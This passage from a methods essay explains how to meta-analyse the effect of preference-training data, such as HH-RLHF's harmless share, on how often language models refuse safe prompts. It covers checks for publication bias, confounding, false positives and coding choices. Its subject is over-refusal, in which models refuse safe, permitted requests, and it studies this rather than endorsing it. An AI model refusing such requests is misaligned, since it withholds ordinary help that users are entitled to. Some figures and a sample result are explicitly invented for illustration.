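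Hölbling and colleagues warn that the combined model may be overfitted, meaning that it describes chance features of these particular studies. The warning is reasonable because the model has six coefficients for 12 effects. If they had clustered by study and followed *AutoAnalysis*'s rule of subtracting the number of coefficients from the number of clusters, they would have had one degree of freedom left.

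The models also had little overlap in format. All GPT-3 studies used single messages, all Claude studies used conversations, and only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, in two studies that also differed in topic. The 82% is therefore weak evidence about what makes language models persuasive, and a synthesis of seven preference-training papers could produce an equally high figure for data.

### Common failures and how to check for them

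HH-RLHF has four test subsets, and a team whose method wins on only some of them may report results only for those. One sign of this is training on all four subsets but reporting results for one. The most direct check is to repeat the analysis with only the papers that report results for every subset used in training. If the methods' advantages shrink, selective reporting is a likely reason.

The standard statistical check is Egger's test, which measures whether less precise studies report larger effects. *AutoAnalysis* does this by adding the standard error to its three-level model as a moderator. It found clear asymmetry in estimates of how much AI helps people, but trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing, added none. The persuasion meta-analysis got the same mixed result. Hölbling and colleagues took it as a sign of low risk, but Vaccaro and colleagues considered trim-and-fill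 inconclusive.

Egger's test is probably even less informative for refusal rates. Many papers use the same 250 safe prompts from XSTest, so the precision of their estimates hardly varies. The standard error of a log odds ratio also depends on the refusal rates themselves, which can make the funnel plot asymmetric without any bias.

A sensitivity analysis avoids this problem by assuming a degree of selection and recalculating the average. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) does this alongside several conventional corrections. Suppose eight significant results in favour of new methods average 0.6 and four other results average 0.1. With equal weights, the average is 0.43. If favourable results were four times as likely to be published, each of the others should count four times, and the average falls to 0.27. In the extreme case, only the other four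 results count and the average is 0.1. If an effect of 0.1 would still matter in practice, this form of selection can't overturn the conclusion.

Time can also confound the estimate, because datasets and base models changed together. Early papers often trained LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, while later ones often trained Llama 3 on UltraFeedback. If the later models refuse fewer safe prompts, either the dataset or the base model could be the cause. Two warning signs of this confounding are a large change in the data coefficient when the base model's release year is added to the regression and a gap between $\beta_W$ and $\beta_B$. The best check is to compare datasets within one family of base models. If too few papers allow that, the effect of data remains confounded with time.

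Testing many moderators on few papers also risks false positives. *What Works to Keep Students in School?* tested ten moderators on 13 studies, found one significant, and rightly advised caution. If none of the ten had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would still be $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. For preference data, it makes sense to choose the harmless share, the type of method and their interaction in advance, and label everything else exploratory. Shuffling the data descriptions among papers and refitting the model a thousand times is another check. If the shuffled descriptions often explain as much variation as the real ones, the estimated share of variation due to data is not credible.

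Finally, a single paper can determine the result. The usual check is to refit the model, leaving out one paper at a time. *AutoAnalysis* instead removed all unusual experiments at once, which reduced one of its main effects from −0.35 to −0.20 but left it significant. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a meta-analysis of how well people judge their own intelligence, averaged the effects within each study before such checks because the standard tools assume that effects are independent. Averaging here would remove the differences between datasets that the analysis is meant to measure, so it is better to drop whole papers from the three-level model.

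A meta-analysis should also recompute the data's share with each dataset left out in turn. In the refusal table above, the share is 96% without the filtered version, 95% without the full version and 14% without the helpful-only version. But the share can stay high even when little variation remains. In the grid from Ivison and colleagues, leaving out Chatbot Arena lowers the data's share only from 89% to 77%, but the total variation falls from 666 to 2.6 because the remaining datasets barely differ. A meta-analysis should therefore report the total variation in its original units alongside every share.

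### Reporting results under alternative codings

Coding decisions can change the answer as much as any statistical choice. In the invented example of four HH-RLHF papers from the section on coding, a straight line through the true harmless shares explains 98% of the variation in refusal. If a coder enters 26% for all four, it explains nothing. A synthesis should therefore repeat its main analysis under several codings:

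| Coding | Treatment of uncertain harmless shares |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | Leave out models with unreported shares |
| Conflicting reports | Try each value that the paper supports |
| Default | Enter 26% for every unspecified use of HH-RLHF |
| Extremes | Choose the plausible values that make data explain the most, then the least |

The default coding is included to show what a less careful synthesis would find. The extremes show how much the missing information could matter. They are deliberately pessimistic, since the true values are unlikely to match them.

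*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* uses a multiverse analysis, which runs a meta-analysis under many reasonable combinations of decisions. If five papers each have two possible harmless shares, there are $2^5 = 32$ combinations. Including or excluding preprints doubles that to 64, and two ways of grading refusals would make 128, all of which a computer can fit quickly. The report should give the median and range of the results and identify the decision that changes them most. The range isn't a confidence interval, because each result has its own sampling uncertainty and some combinations are more plausible than others.

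A complete statement of an invented result might read: "In 45 papers with harmless shares from 0% to 51%, differences in preference data explained 48% of the heterogeneity in refusal of safe prompts (95% interval 12% to 76%). The estimate ranged from 31% to 58% across 128 analyses. Within papers, raising the harmless share from 0% to 26% increased the log odds of refusal by 1.4. Only six papers trained the same method on more than one dataset."
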